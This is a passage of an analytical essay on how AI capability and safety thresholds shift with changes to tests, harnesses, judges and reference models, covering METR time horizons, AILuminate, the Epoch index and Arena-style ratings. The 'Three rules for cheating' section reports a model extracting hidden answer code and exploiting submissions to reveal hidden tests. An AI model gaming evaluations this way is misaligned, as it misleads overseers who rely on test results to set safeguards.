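Here *t* is the length of a task and *p* is the system's chance of completing it. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the system's 50% time horizon. The slope, β, reflects how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates *h* and β separately for each system.

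If *h* is 60 minutes and β is 1, the system has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task. METR also reports an 80% time horizon, which is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), or 15 minutes for this system. If β were 0.5, the 80% horizon would be less than 4 minutes, although the 50% horizon would still be an hour.

This is the S-shaped curve from the previous section, with ln *h* as the system's level and ln *t* as the difficulty. Item response theory usually estimates difficulty from the test takers' results. METR uses human working time instead, so that a two-hour horizon can be interpreted without comparing the system to others. The two hours refer to how long people take, not how long the system works, since AI systems are usually much faster than people on the tasks they can do.

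### The January 2026 revision

In January 2026, METR released a new version of its estimates, Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which took the total from 170 to 228, and changed the definition or the human time of another 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. The announcement lists the old and new estimates for seven models, with 95% confidence intervals.

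| Model | Old 50% horizon (minutes) | New 50% horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
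| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |

All 21 pairs of models kept their order, so Kendall's tau between the two versions is 1, even though changes in individual horizons ranged from −57% to +55%.

The perfect tau is less impressive than it looks. Ten of the pairs compare a version of GPT-4 with one of the five later models, whose horizons were at least six times as long. Some agreement was also expected because METR left 102 of the tasks unchanged. The two versions of GPT-4 had horizons three minutes apart on the old estimates and are practically tied on the new ones.

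Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a 50% horizon of at least two hours. On the old estimates, GPT-5 was the first to reach that threshold, in August 2025. On the new ones it was o3, which OpenAI had released in April, so the safeguards should have started four months earlier. Both versions of GPT-4 passed a five-minute threshold on the old estimates but fail it on the new ones. The threshold drift is therefore negative at two hours, where a system now needs less real capability to pass, and positive at five minutes, where it needs more.

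The confidence intervals weaken the two-hour example considerably. On the new estimates, o3 passes by one minute, with an interval of 74 to 201 minutes. When METR ran o3 on the new tasks in a separate comparison of harnesses, it got 119 minutes in Inspect and 116 in Vivaria, both just under two hours. GPT-5's intervals include two hours under both versions. So the data don't establish which of these models has a two-hour horizon, and a rule that uses only the point estimates will sometimes pass or fail a model by chance.

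The result for a three-hour threshold doesn't depend on a one-minute difference. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first to reach it on the old estimates, in November 2025, while GPT-5 was first on the new estimates, three months earlier. But GPT-5's new interval also includes three hours.

The intervals overstate the uncertainty about the change between versions. METR calculates them by resampling task families, tasks and attempts, so they allow for an entirely new set of tasks. But most of the old tasks are still in the new version. Even so, the new estimate for the November 2023 GPT-4 is below its old interval.

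METR attributes most of the change in time horizons to the change in tasks and to random variation between runs. On the old tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, while on the new tasks it was 116 and 119. The five models that ran the old tasks in both harnesses ranked in the same order, although the switch to Inspect lowered GPT-4o's horizon by 35% and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 34%. Only GPT-4o's and o3's average success rates differed significantly between the harnesses.

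METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, so the new version estimates a slightly different quantity. The additional long tasks have narrowed the intervals for the strongest models, and METR considers the new version an improvement overall, but improving a test can move a threshold as easily as damaging it can.

The estimated pace of progress changed too. For models released since 2023, the longest horizon doubled every 165 days on the old estimates and every 131 days on the new ones. The measured pace therefore depends on the choice of tasks, even with human hours as the unit.

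### New analyses of the same runs

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The old procedure penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. No model attempted the tasks again, but removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

METR then tried other reasonable ways of analysing the data, concentrating on Claude Opus 4.6. That model had the longest 50% horizon at the time, so it was closest to the long end of the task range, where little data constrains the curve.

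| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks, adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

The model passes an eight-hour threshold in the first analysis and misses it in the other three.

About 15% of the tasks are public, so models might have seen them in training. Leaving these tasks out generally changes a model's 50% horizon by no more than 10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%. The difference comes mainly from a small group of public research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. It succeeded every time at one that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine because Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at optimisation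 tasks. A handful of tasks can move one model's horizon by hours while barely affecting the others, which could also change the order of models with similar scores.

Errors in the human times also have a large effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Where nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, METR uses a researcher's estimate, and 80% of those are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. To adjust for this, METR added more noise to the times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to times with no noise. The method is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out a true reduction in frontier models' horizons of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

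The 50% and 80% horizons can move in opposite directions. AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve drops to 80% at a shorter task length and to 50% at a longer one. METR demonstrated this by counting all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

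If two models do equally well on long tasks, the one that makes more mistakes on easy tasks could have the longer 50% horizon. Rank-order validity would then fail because of the formula alone. METR found this effect to be substantial only for Opus 4.6, so it is mainly a concern for models whose horizons are near the end of the range of tasks.

With other reasonable curves, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. Moss (2026), however, argues in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons overstate current capability by roughly a factor of ten, because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length and don't account for how much difficulty varies between tasks of the same length.

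GPT-5's reliability varies widely among tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeds at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. A user who needs 80% reliability on any given task must therefore keep to much shorter tasks than one who needs it only on a typical task. A threshold on the 80% horizon is ambiguous until somebody specifies which kind of reliability is required.

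METR still regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. Most of its alternative analyses gave results within the published confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

### Three rules for cheating

METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same type of harness. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that a task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. On another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

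METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours. Discarding attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because this leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement, and it warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

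The choice of rule can also affect the order. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a horizon of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both. Applying the lenient rule to every model would raise the other models' horizons too, but probably by less, since they cheated less often. Unlike a uniformly stricter judge, a change in this rule affects some systems' scores more than others.

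Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's skill, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly, but counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR therefore relied on other evidence, including benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that Sol fell short of the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR states that this did not change its conclusions.

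### What an hour of human time means

An hour stays the same length when METR changes its tasks, so human time seems a good basis for a threshold, but people differ greatly in how long they need. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of one of METR's own software projects to fix the same problems. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half. The AI systems they tested failed this commenting task in all 30 attempts.

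Those systems' success rates on the project matched METR's other results reasonably well when Kwa and colleagues used the contractors' times, but poorly when they used the maintainers' times. METR therefore advises people to read a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project. A threshold of "one day of expert work" could be several times more demanding if the expert already knows the code.

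Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the people who had done the timed tasks. It was only about 1.5 hours, even though METR had paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early on tasks they found hard. The result still makes it difficult to claim that a system with a given horizon matches a person who works for that long.

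METR (2026) lists other choices that affect the unit. Using the arithmetic mean of people's times instead of the geometric mean would make the average task about 25% longer. Treating a failed attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than the time spent on it would also raise the figures. METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks listed at eight hours or more.

The type of work matters even more. Horizons are similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two hours on METR's software tasks and about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A two-hour threshold should therefore specify the type of task as well as the worker.

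Even two sets of software tasks can give quite different time horizons. Kwa and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified to calculate horizons for six models, relying on annotators' estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code.

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks (minutes) | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 39.2 | 51.2 |
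| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29.0 | 16.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18.2 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 | 0.8 |

Only one of the 15 pairs of models is ranked differently on METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.87. That pair is the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are almost tied on SWE-bench Verified. The time horizons agree much less well. Claude 3 Opus's horizon is 7.8 times as long on METR's tasks as on SWE-bench Verified, while o1's is 0.8 times as long. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet passes a ten-minute threshold on METR's tasks but not on SWE-bench Verified.

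The annotators seem to have underestimated how long the easier repairs take. METR's contractors tried four that the annotators had estimated would take under 15 minutes, and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The sample is tiny, but such underestimates would explain why the horizons of the weaker models, which depend most on easy tasks, shrank the most.

Equal steps in human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve that can never fall, and fitted it to the data. The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere.

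Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. Thresholds at 4 and 15 minutes would represent fairly similar levels of capability. Nguyen and Fithian's curve was better than METR's line at predicting success on tasks left out of the fitting, and the improvement came mostly from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their new estimates for these models are outside METR's 95% intervals.

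Because all the systems share one curve, converting their estimated abilities into human time cannot reverse their order. Nguyen and Fithian also tried rescaling the abilities without the conversion, and got numbers almost identical to METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). They suggest that METR's method may be measuring general ability on these tasks rather than a true time horizon. This makes little difference to a ranking, but a threshold of ten minutes depends on the conversion, which is least reliable in that part of the scale. No one knows whether the straight line continues beyond 30 hours, the length of METR's longest tasks, so a threshold of a month's work would rely on extrapolation.

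### One model and two harnesses on the same day

METR's change of harness had modest effects, but a harness can matter far more. *Coding Agents Have Converged* found that changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 29.8 points. Suppose a tester runs one model twice on the same day on a puzzle test such as ARC-AGI-3. The model scores 60% in a standard harness that the tester uses for every developer's models, and 97% in a harness that its own developer built to manage the information the model sees as it works.

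The model and the date are the same, so the 37-point difference comes from the harness and not from progress in the model. The model would pass a 90% threshold in one harness and miss it by a wide margin in the other.

The standard score is better for comparing models, since a leaderboard that mixed harnesses would favour developers who had built their own. A safety team should give more weight to the 97% score, because a determined user would choose the harness that works best. Two scores for one model can't show whether changing the harness would alter the ranking of several models.

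### Toxicity scores after retraining

Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores texts from 0 to 1 according to how likely a reader is to find them toxic. Researchers commonly count a text as toxic if it scores at least 0.5, and compare language models by the share of toxic texts they produce. Jigsaw has retrained the system several times, so the same text can get different scores at different times.

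Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, used a newer version of the toxicity scorer to rescore existing outputs from the models in HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite. The ranking of the models changed even though the texts were the same, so both the order and the level of the scores depended on the scorer's version. The version change also made some published comparisons unfair, because researchers had scored their own model with the current version but copied the other models' results from older papers.

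The ranking of models can change even if a retrained scorer keeps every text in the same order. Suppose models A and B each write ten texts. Six of A's texts score 0.55 for toxicity, four of B's score 0.90, and all the others score 0.20. At a cut-off of 0.5, A's toxicity rate is 60% and B's is 40%. If the retrained scorer lowers every score by 0.1, the texts stay in the same order, but A's rate falls to zero and B's stays at 40%, so B is now rated the more toxic model. The same can happen on any benchmark that marks each answer as a pass or a fail and then counts the passes.

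Jigsaw has announced that it will end its Perspective service after 2026. Researchers will then be unable to use it to score old and new outputs together, so they will have no direct way to compare a new model's toxicity rate with those in earlier papers.

OpenAI warns developers about the same problem in the documentation for its moderation service, which scores texts for several categories of harmful content. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so developers who base their own rules on the category scores may need to recalibrate those rules. For example, a website that blocks posts with a harassment score above 0.7 would have to check after each upgrade whether 0.7 still separates the posts it wants to block from the rest.

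## Grades and indices defined by comparison with other systems

If a score depends on how other systems perform, a threshold can move even when nobody changes the test or the judge. Norm-referenced grades work this way by design. Ratings based on head-to-head comparisons and indices that combine many benchmarks also depend on other systems, though less visibly.

### AILuminate's five grades

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops AI tests. A chatbot receives single prompts designed to draw out harmful answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. A group of language models flags the answers that violate the benchmark's guidelines. The score is the percentage of violating answers, so lower is better.

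Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, explain how MLCommons converts this percentage into a grade. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, meaning those with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. Four of the five grades depend on the ratio of a system's score to this reference.

| Grade | Share of violating answers |
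|---|---|
| Excellent | under 0.1% of all answers |
| Very Good | up to 0.5 times the reference |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | from 1.5 to 3 times the reference |
| Poor | 3 times the reference or more |

A chatbot that gives violating answers 2% of the time can therefore earn three different grades.

| Reference | Ratio for a chatbot at 2% | Grade | Upper limit for "Good" |
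|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.67 | Good | 4.5% |
| 1% | 2.00 | Fair | 1.5% |
| 0.6% | 3.33 | Poor | 0.9% |

The chatbot hasn't changed, and neither has its rank among the systems MLCommons had already tested, because dividing every score by the same reference preserves their order. The small open models that lowered the reference enter the ranking above the chatbot. If a company had promised to use only chatbots graded "Good" or better, it would have to drop this one.

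The reference for the overall grades is the second-lowest violation rate among accessible systems. Adding more systems can't raise it, so the grades can only become stricter as long as the prompts, the evaluator and the definition of "accessible" stay the same. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, which would raise the general standard of safety.

Grades for a single hazard can become more lenient, however, because MLCommons takes the reference for each hazard from the same two systems. Suppose the current pair have rates of 1% and 2% on hate speech, so the reference is 2%. A new pair with better overall scores might have rates of 3% and 4%, which would double the reference to 4%. A chatbot with a rate of 3.5% would then rise from "Fair" to "Good" on hate speech without having improved.

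Only the threshold for "Excellent" is fixed, and Ghosh and colleagues report that no system had reached it. If small open models became safe enough, some of the relative grades would be redundant. At a reference rate of 0.2%, for example, "Very Good" would require a rate of 0.1% or less, which is practically the same as "Excellent".

MLCommons mentions no change of reference on its results page for version 1.0, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, so the example shows what the rules imply rather than a drift that has already occurred. MLCommons also requires anyone who quotes a grade to give the benchmark's version and the date they retrieved the result. This is sensible because a grade can expire, but a reader would still need the reference score to work out the violation rate behind the grade.

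### The case for relative grades

MLCommons wants a grade that non-experts can understand and reason with, according to Peter Mattson, one of the project's chairs, in AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). Few people know whether a 2% violation rate on deliberately provocative prompts is good, but a grade that means "similar to the best small open models" at least shows them what they could get elsewhere. It also gives developers a target that others have already reached. The rules guarantee that at least two accessible systems will earn "Good" or better.

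This works well for a buyer who has to choose one of the chatbots on the market. But Ghosh and colleagues also intend the top-level grade to help answer questions such as "Should I release this system?", which a comparison can't settle. If the best small models gave violating answers 20% of the time, a system with the same rate would still be graded "Good". A chatbot that receives a million such prompts and has a 2% violation rate will produce about 20,000 violating answers, whatever its grade. MLCommons defines "Good" as competitive "given the present state of the art" and warns that a good result doesn't mean a model is safe.

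MLCommons designed its evaluator to miss as few violations as possible, so it often flags harmless answers by mistake. Ghosh and colleagues also argue that comparison with the reference systems substantially reduces the effect of this bias on the ratio, because the reference systems are subject to the same bias. That is true if the evaluator multiplies every violation rate by the same factor, such as 1.5, because the ratios then stay the same.

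Mistakes on harmless answers, by contrast, add roughly the same amount to every score. Suppose a chatbot's true violation rate is 2% and the reference's is 1%. The correct ratio is 2, and the grade should be "Fair". If the evaluator catches every violation but also flags 3% of harmless answers, the measured rates are 4.94% and 3.97%. The ratio falls to 1.24 and the grade rises to "Good". This error pulls every ratio towards 1, which makes differences in safety look smaller than they are, but it doesn't change the order of the systems.

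The absolute threshold is even more vulnerable to evaluator error. With the same evaluator, a perfectly safe chatbot would have a measured violation rate of 3%, thirty times the 0.1% limit for "Excellent". An absolute threshold is therefore reliable only if the evaluator is accurate near it. MLCommons has people check a small share of the answers, but with a limit this low, even a very low rate of false alarms can affect the grade.

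### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, and regularly updates it. The index uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which leaves the zero and the unit open. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the organisation sets both by fixing two models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If *C* is a model's estimated capability before scaling, its index value is

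ECI = 130 + 20 × (*C* − *C*ₛ)/(*C*₅ − *C*ₛ),

where *C*ₛ and *C*₅ are the estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The formula makes every value depend on the estimated distance between the two fixed models. Epoch fits all the data together, so new results for either fixed model can change the other models' values. In this invented example, new benchmark results raise the estimate for GPT-5 from 3.0 to 3.5, and all the other estimates stay the same.

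| Model | Estimate *C* | ECI before | ECI after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.0 | 120 | 122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0 | 130 | 130 |
| Middle model | 2.0 | 140 | 138 |
| GPT-5 | 3.0, then 3.5 | 150 | 150 |
| Newest model | 4.0 | 160 | 154 |

The order is unchanged, but the newest model drops below a threshold of 155. Most of the evidence for this change concerns GPT-5, the only recent model whose value doesn't move. The shift is largest for the models furthest from the two anchors, which include the newest and most capable models, the ones a safety threshold is likely to concern. Epoch reports no uncertainty for the two anchors because each model's interval describes its position relative to them.

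Six points is a large shift on this scale. Epoch AI notes in its *FAQ* that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch expects revisions to be small in practice, but it warns that a model's value may change even when its own results haven't, that absolute values are "meaningless by themselves", and that it may revisit the two fixed points. When a reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* asked how Epoch would re-base the index over time, the reply was that the rough plan is to keep the current scaling.

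Two versions of an index aren't necessarily interchangeable just because they use the same anchors. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* also sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, but gets different values for other models. It uses more benchmarks, leaves out eight that people find easy, and treats a model at each thinking-length setting as a separate system. Anthropic has its own internal version, and revised the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document describing the model and its safety tests) to distinguish that version from the public one. Anyone setting a threshold of 155 therefore needs to specify the version.

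Re-estimation can also reverse the order of models with close scores. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 to 160. New benchmark results could easily reverse a one-point lead.

Translating an index value into expected performance on a particular benchmark can give it a more lasting meaning. By Epoch's estimates, a model at 140 should score about 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. If a developer wrote "expected to score at least 70% on ARC-AGI" into its framework, the threshold would still hold after a change to the index's zero or unit, because predicted scores would stay the same. The developer would still need to allow for revised estimates and consider whether and how a score of 70% on ARC-AGI relates to danger.

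### When an index replaces its tests

The Intelligence Index, published by the company Artificial Analysis, is a weighted average of scores on a set of tests. Most of those scores don't depend on other systems, but the company replaces tests when the leading models do too well on them, so the scale as a whole still depends on how those models perform.

In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 of the index with 63 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On version 4.3, in September, it scored 51. Artificial Analysis announced that two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, shared first place with 53. A firm that used only models with at least 60 points could have chosen Opus 5 in August but no model in September.

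Scores fell because the tests changed, not because the models had become worse. Version 4.2 of the index dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that models had saturated, and added two demanding tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). One of them, GDP.pdf, requires a model to answer questions about long professional documents and gives credit only if the answer meets every criterion. Astra had the highest score on it, 33.2%. Version 4.3 then replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, and a test of banking assistance with one of automating office work. For example, if a test counts for 10% of an average, replacing one on which a model scores 93% with one on which it scores 33% lowers the model's average by 6 points.

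Such replacements affect the gaps between models as well as the level of their scores. A launch-time analysis in OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* put Astra about level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Intelligence Index. Astra led Sol by 4 points on version 4.2 and by 6 on version 4.3, so within days it went from looking like a minor update to looking like a clear advance, although neither model had changed. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has a weight of 10%, accounts for nearly 2 of those 6 points because Astra scored 19.2 percentage points higher than Sol on it.

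An earlier revision, version 4.1, shows what can happen to the rank order. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists scores from 7 June 2026, shortly before the revision, and Artificial Analysis (2026) published the new scores later that month.

| Model | 7 June | Version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 |

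The top two lost about 5 points each and stayed in order. MiniMax M3 lost almost 11, and its lead of 3.2 points over DeepSeek V4 Pro disappeared. The revision gave more weight to multi-step tasks, and MiniMax M3 was presumably weaker on those than on the material they displaced. A buyer comparing the two would have preferred MiniMax on 7 June but would have had no reason to prefer either two weeks later.

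The leaders' relative positions also changed on the company's separate Coding Agent Index. When Astra launched, it scored 67, behind Fable 5.1's 70 and about level with Muse Spark 1.3. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 9 September, reports Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 62 and Muse Spark 1.3 at 54. The later scores include Terminal-Bench 4.0, which probably explains much of the difference.

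Changing the judges had much less effect than changing the tests. For version 4.1.1, the company replaced the language models that grade three of the tests. Most models' scores moved by less than a point, and the same models stayed at the top. The largest change was a gain of 2.7 points for Muse Spark 1.2, which is small compared with the fall from 63 to 51 but nearly as large as the gap between first and fourth place on version 4.3.

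Artificial Analysis has good reasons for its revisions. Saturated tests no longer separate the leading models, and the newer versions rely more on private questions, which developers can't train on. The company had held back updates during a run of major releases to keep the index stable. The loss of continuity hardly matters to a buyer who consults the current table, because the company recalculates scores under the new version, but it matters a lot to anyone who has written a number into a contract or a policy. Version 5.0 followed in October and removed four more tests.

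### Ratings from pairwise comparisons

Some evaluations never give an answer a score of its own. On Arena, a public website, people see answers from two models and choose the one they prefer. A rating system then finds the numbers that best explain who won. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the probability that model *i* beats model *j* is

*P* = 1/(1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400)),

where *R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Only the difference between the ratings appears in the formula, so adding 500 to every rating would change none of the predictions. The votes contain no information about where zero should be, or about whether the winning answers were any good. If every model on the site gave terrible medical advice, the least terrible would still have the highest rating.

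Someone has to choose a fixed point for the ratings, such as an average of 1,000. Three models might then have ratings of 900, 1,000 and 1,100. If a fourth model is added that is 400 points stronger than the best of them, each of the older models loses 125 points to keep the average at 1,000. The model at 1,100 falls to 975, below a threshold of 1,000, although it would still beat its old rivals as often as before.

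Fixing one model's rating avoids this problem because new models then can't lower the whole scale. Artificial Analysis sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1,000 on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects that counts for 15% of its Intelligence Index. The threshold still depends on how well the company estimates each model's distance from GPT-5.5. When it changed the statistical method for calculating the ratings, scores shifted while the order was "largely preserved".

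The fixed point can also be a group of people. In June 2026, the company set the scale of GDPval-AA, which tests professional tasks from many occupations, so that human experts had a rating of 1,000. The rating then showed more than rank order, because a model above 1,000 should win more than half of its comparisons with the experts. In September, the company changed the fixed point to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. A rating of 1,000 now represents expert level only if that model is 600 points above the experts. Even with people as the fixed point, the rating reflects which work the judges prefer, and the judges on this test are language models.

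To include AA-Briefcase in an average with ordinary test scores, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5's rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25, which adds 3.75 points to its index score. The company freezes the rating used in the index when it adds a model. Raschka points out in *AA Intelligence Index* that the published rating can change afterwards, so it may no longer match the frozen one. Freezing keeps a model's total from changing whenever a competitor appears, but two models with the same published rating today may have received different credit for it. Epoch leaves ratings of this kind out of the ECI because its method needs scores between 0 and 1.

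### Safety by comparison with an earlier model

Developers and regulators sometimes use a comparison to support an absolute claim, arguing that a new model is safe enough because it is no more dangerous than one they have already accepted. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, allows a version of this argument. The Code's safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, normally requires independent outside experts to evaluate them.

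A developer can skip that step if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies with the Code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The two models must perform comparably on benchmarks and have similar features, such as their architecture. The only other exemption is for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that developers need not publish summaries of the safety framework and model report for models that are "similarly safe or safer".

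The rule saves effort where outside evaluation would probably add little, as with a slightly smaller version of an approved model. It also avoids some problems with thresholds. The developer can run both models on the same test, with the same judge and harness, so it doesn't matter whether 60% means the same as it did last year. But small differences could accumulate if each new model became the reference for the next. If every model may score 2 points higher than its reference on a test of dangerous knowledge, the fifth new model can score 10 points higher than the one the outside experts examined. Developers should therefore compare each new model with the one the experts examined.

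Anthropic (2026) made a related argument in the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8. It concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model, and that catastrophic risks from deploying Opus 4.8 "remain low given our current mitigations". The comparison was only part of the evidence. Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4.8 could help with chemical and biological weapons or automate AI research, and whether it showed dangerous misaligned behaviour.

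For the step from "less capable" to "low risk" to hold, five things must be true.

1. The risk from the earlier model really is acceptable, on evidence that doesn't come from another comparison.
2. The new model is no more capable in each dangerous skill, and not just on average.
3. The new model is no more inclined to cause harm, and its safeguards are at least as strong.
4. The new model's users, tools and permissions give it no more opportunity to cause harm.
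5. The outside world hasn't become more vulnerable since the earlier assessment.

Comparing a model with an earlier one requires separate evidence about the earlier model, which is easy to overlook. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's own assessment that the risk of significant harm from Mythos Preview's misaligned actions was "very low, but higher than for previous models". Because the risk was higher than for previous models, comparison with them could not by itself show that it was acceptable. A developer can use a reference model to clear weaker models, but it has to judge risk directly whenever it builds its most capable model yet.

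Such judgements can change. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the alignment risk stated in its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from "low" to "very low", to match the rest of the document. In the later card for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk as "low rather than very low", because reports of models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Such incidents can also cast doubt on older models that passed similar tests. If a developer had cleared five weaker models by comparing them with one reference model, a higher risk estimate for the reference would weaken the case for clearing all five, even if the ranking of all six stayed the same.

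A model with a lower overall score than another may still be more capable in a particular dangerous skill. Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialised model may receive a low ECI value despite being very capable in its field. A model trained mainly on biology could therefore score well below Mythos Preview on the index but be more capable in virology.

Chance can also hide a difference between two models, as it does among the leaders on a saturated benchmark. Showing that one model is no more capable than another requires a test large enough to detect the smallest difference that would matter.

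A weaker model can cause more harm than a stronger one if it gives people more opportunity for misuse. A reference model with 1,000 vetted users and a one-in-a-million chance per user of serious misuse each year would be expected to cause 0.001 incidents a year. A weaker model with half that chance per user but 10 million users would be expected to cause 5. Conversely, xAI argued that Grok Code Fast 1 posed little risk partly because people would use it mainly for programming.

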